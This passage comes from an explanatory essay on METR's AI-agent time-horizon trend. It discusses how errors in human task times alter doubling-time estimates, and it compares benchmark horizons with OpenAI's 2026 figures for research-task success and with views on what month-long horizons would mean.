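If every recorded human time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but each milestone would arrive later. A factor of ten would delay each milestone by 3.3 doublings, which is about 21 months on the slower trend and 10 months on the faster one.

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, although the horizons themselves changed much more. Because growth compounds, a doubling time 10% longer than 88.6 days would lower the one-year forecast from 93 hours to about 72. This difference is minor compared with the effect of choosing a different starting date.

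Errors in measured task times change the slope of the trend line if they grow with task length. In a critique of METR's chart published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's times probably contain such an error. METR's own engineers completed a set of tasks from METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than the people hired to provide the human completion times. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute but could save a lot on one that takes a newcomer ten hours, so using experts' times would shorten the long tasks more than the short ones.

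Suppose horizons grew from one minute to ten hours, a factor of 600, but an expert would need only one hour for the ten-hour tasks and would still need one minute for the one-minute tasks. Real growth would then be a factor of 60, and a doubling time of seven months would become 11 months. Growth would be substantially slower but still exponential.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, the bias works in the opposite direction, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

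Kwa thinks neither kind of error would change the long-run trend much, because METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated twofold, only 12 of those doublings would be real, and the true doubling time would be 8% longer than estimated. In a short window with only six doublings, the same error would mean the true doubling time was 20% longer. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this problem about the acceleration in 2025.

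### From benchmark tasks to real work

A steady trend on METR's tasks is useful to an employer only if agents are improving at a similar rate on ordinary work. Gary Marcus raised an early version of this objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025. He praised the quality of METR's tasks but rejected its use of human time to measure their difficulty. He also thought people were reading far too much into the chart, and cited as an example a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour.

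Kwa and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They checked each task for 16 features that tend to make real work harder than a benchmark, such as limited resources or a novel situation, and counted tasks with more of these features as messier. As Witkin points out, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. But success rose at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the level of performance differed greatly between fields.

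This is moderately good evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to tidy software problems, but it doesn't cover very messy work. None of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it gives the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table come from a logistic success curve drawn through the two rates for each month. Each rate covers a range of task lengths, and the curve uses the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

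| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a rate between those of METR's two trends. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. These results suggest that agents are quickly taking on longer research tasks, but that the length of task they can complete reliably has increased very little.

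The 80% horizons are fragile because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. The mix of tasks may also have changed between the two months. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a larger share of monitoring tasks would raise the average success rate even if the agents had not improved.

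Naam reaches a similar conclusion about reliability from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it matches the table partly by coincidence. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

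Part of the gap in level arises because OpenAI and METR count different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who know the code, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, then a task of 2 hours 13 minutes at OpenAI would take 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, roughly where METR's chart puts leading models at 50% success. The same conversion turns 16 minutes into 1.3 to 4.8 hours, well short of the nearly nine hours that Naam's comparison implies. The benchmark trend therefore seems a better guide to the 50% horizon in real research than to the 80% horizon, at least at one company over seven months.

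### When tasks take months

Extending the trend line for another two years gives horizons of months, and it is uncertain what horizons that long would mean. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to share between people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month of software work is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If all large projects were collections of tasks lasting a week or two, an agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size.

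Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to complete it. A project might take one person 1,000 hours but a team only 100. If team time determines how hard a task is for agents, an agent that can manage 100 hours of connected work would be credited with a 1,000-hour horizon. Solo time and team time have been almost equal for tasks of up to about 20 hours. If team time grows more slowly than solo time for longer tasks, horizons measured in solo time could start to grow faster than exponentially even though agents were improving at the same rate as before.

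Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller parts would work completely. Someone has to divide it so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole, and she guesses that this could take two months for a six-month project. If so, an agent would need a two-month horizon for the planning, even if every other part took a week.
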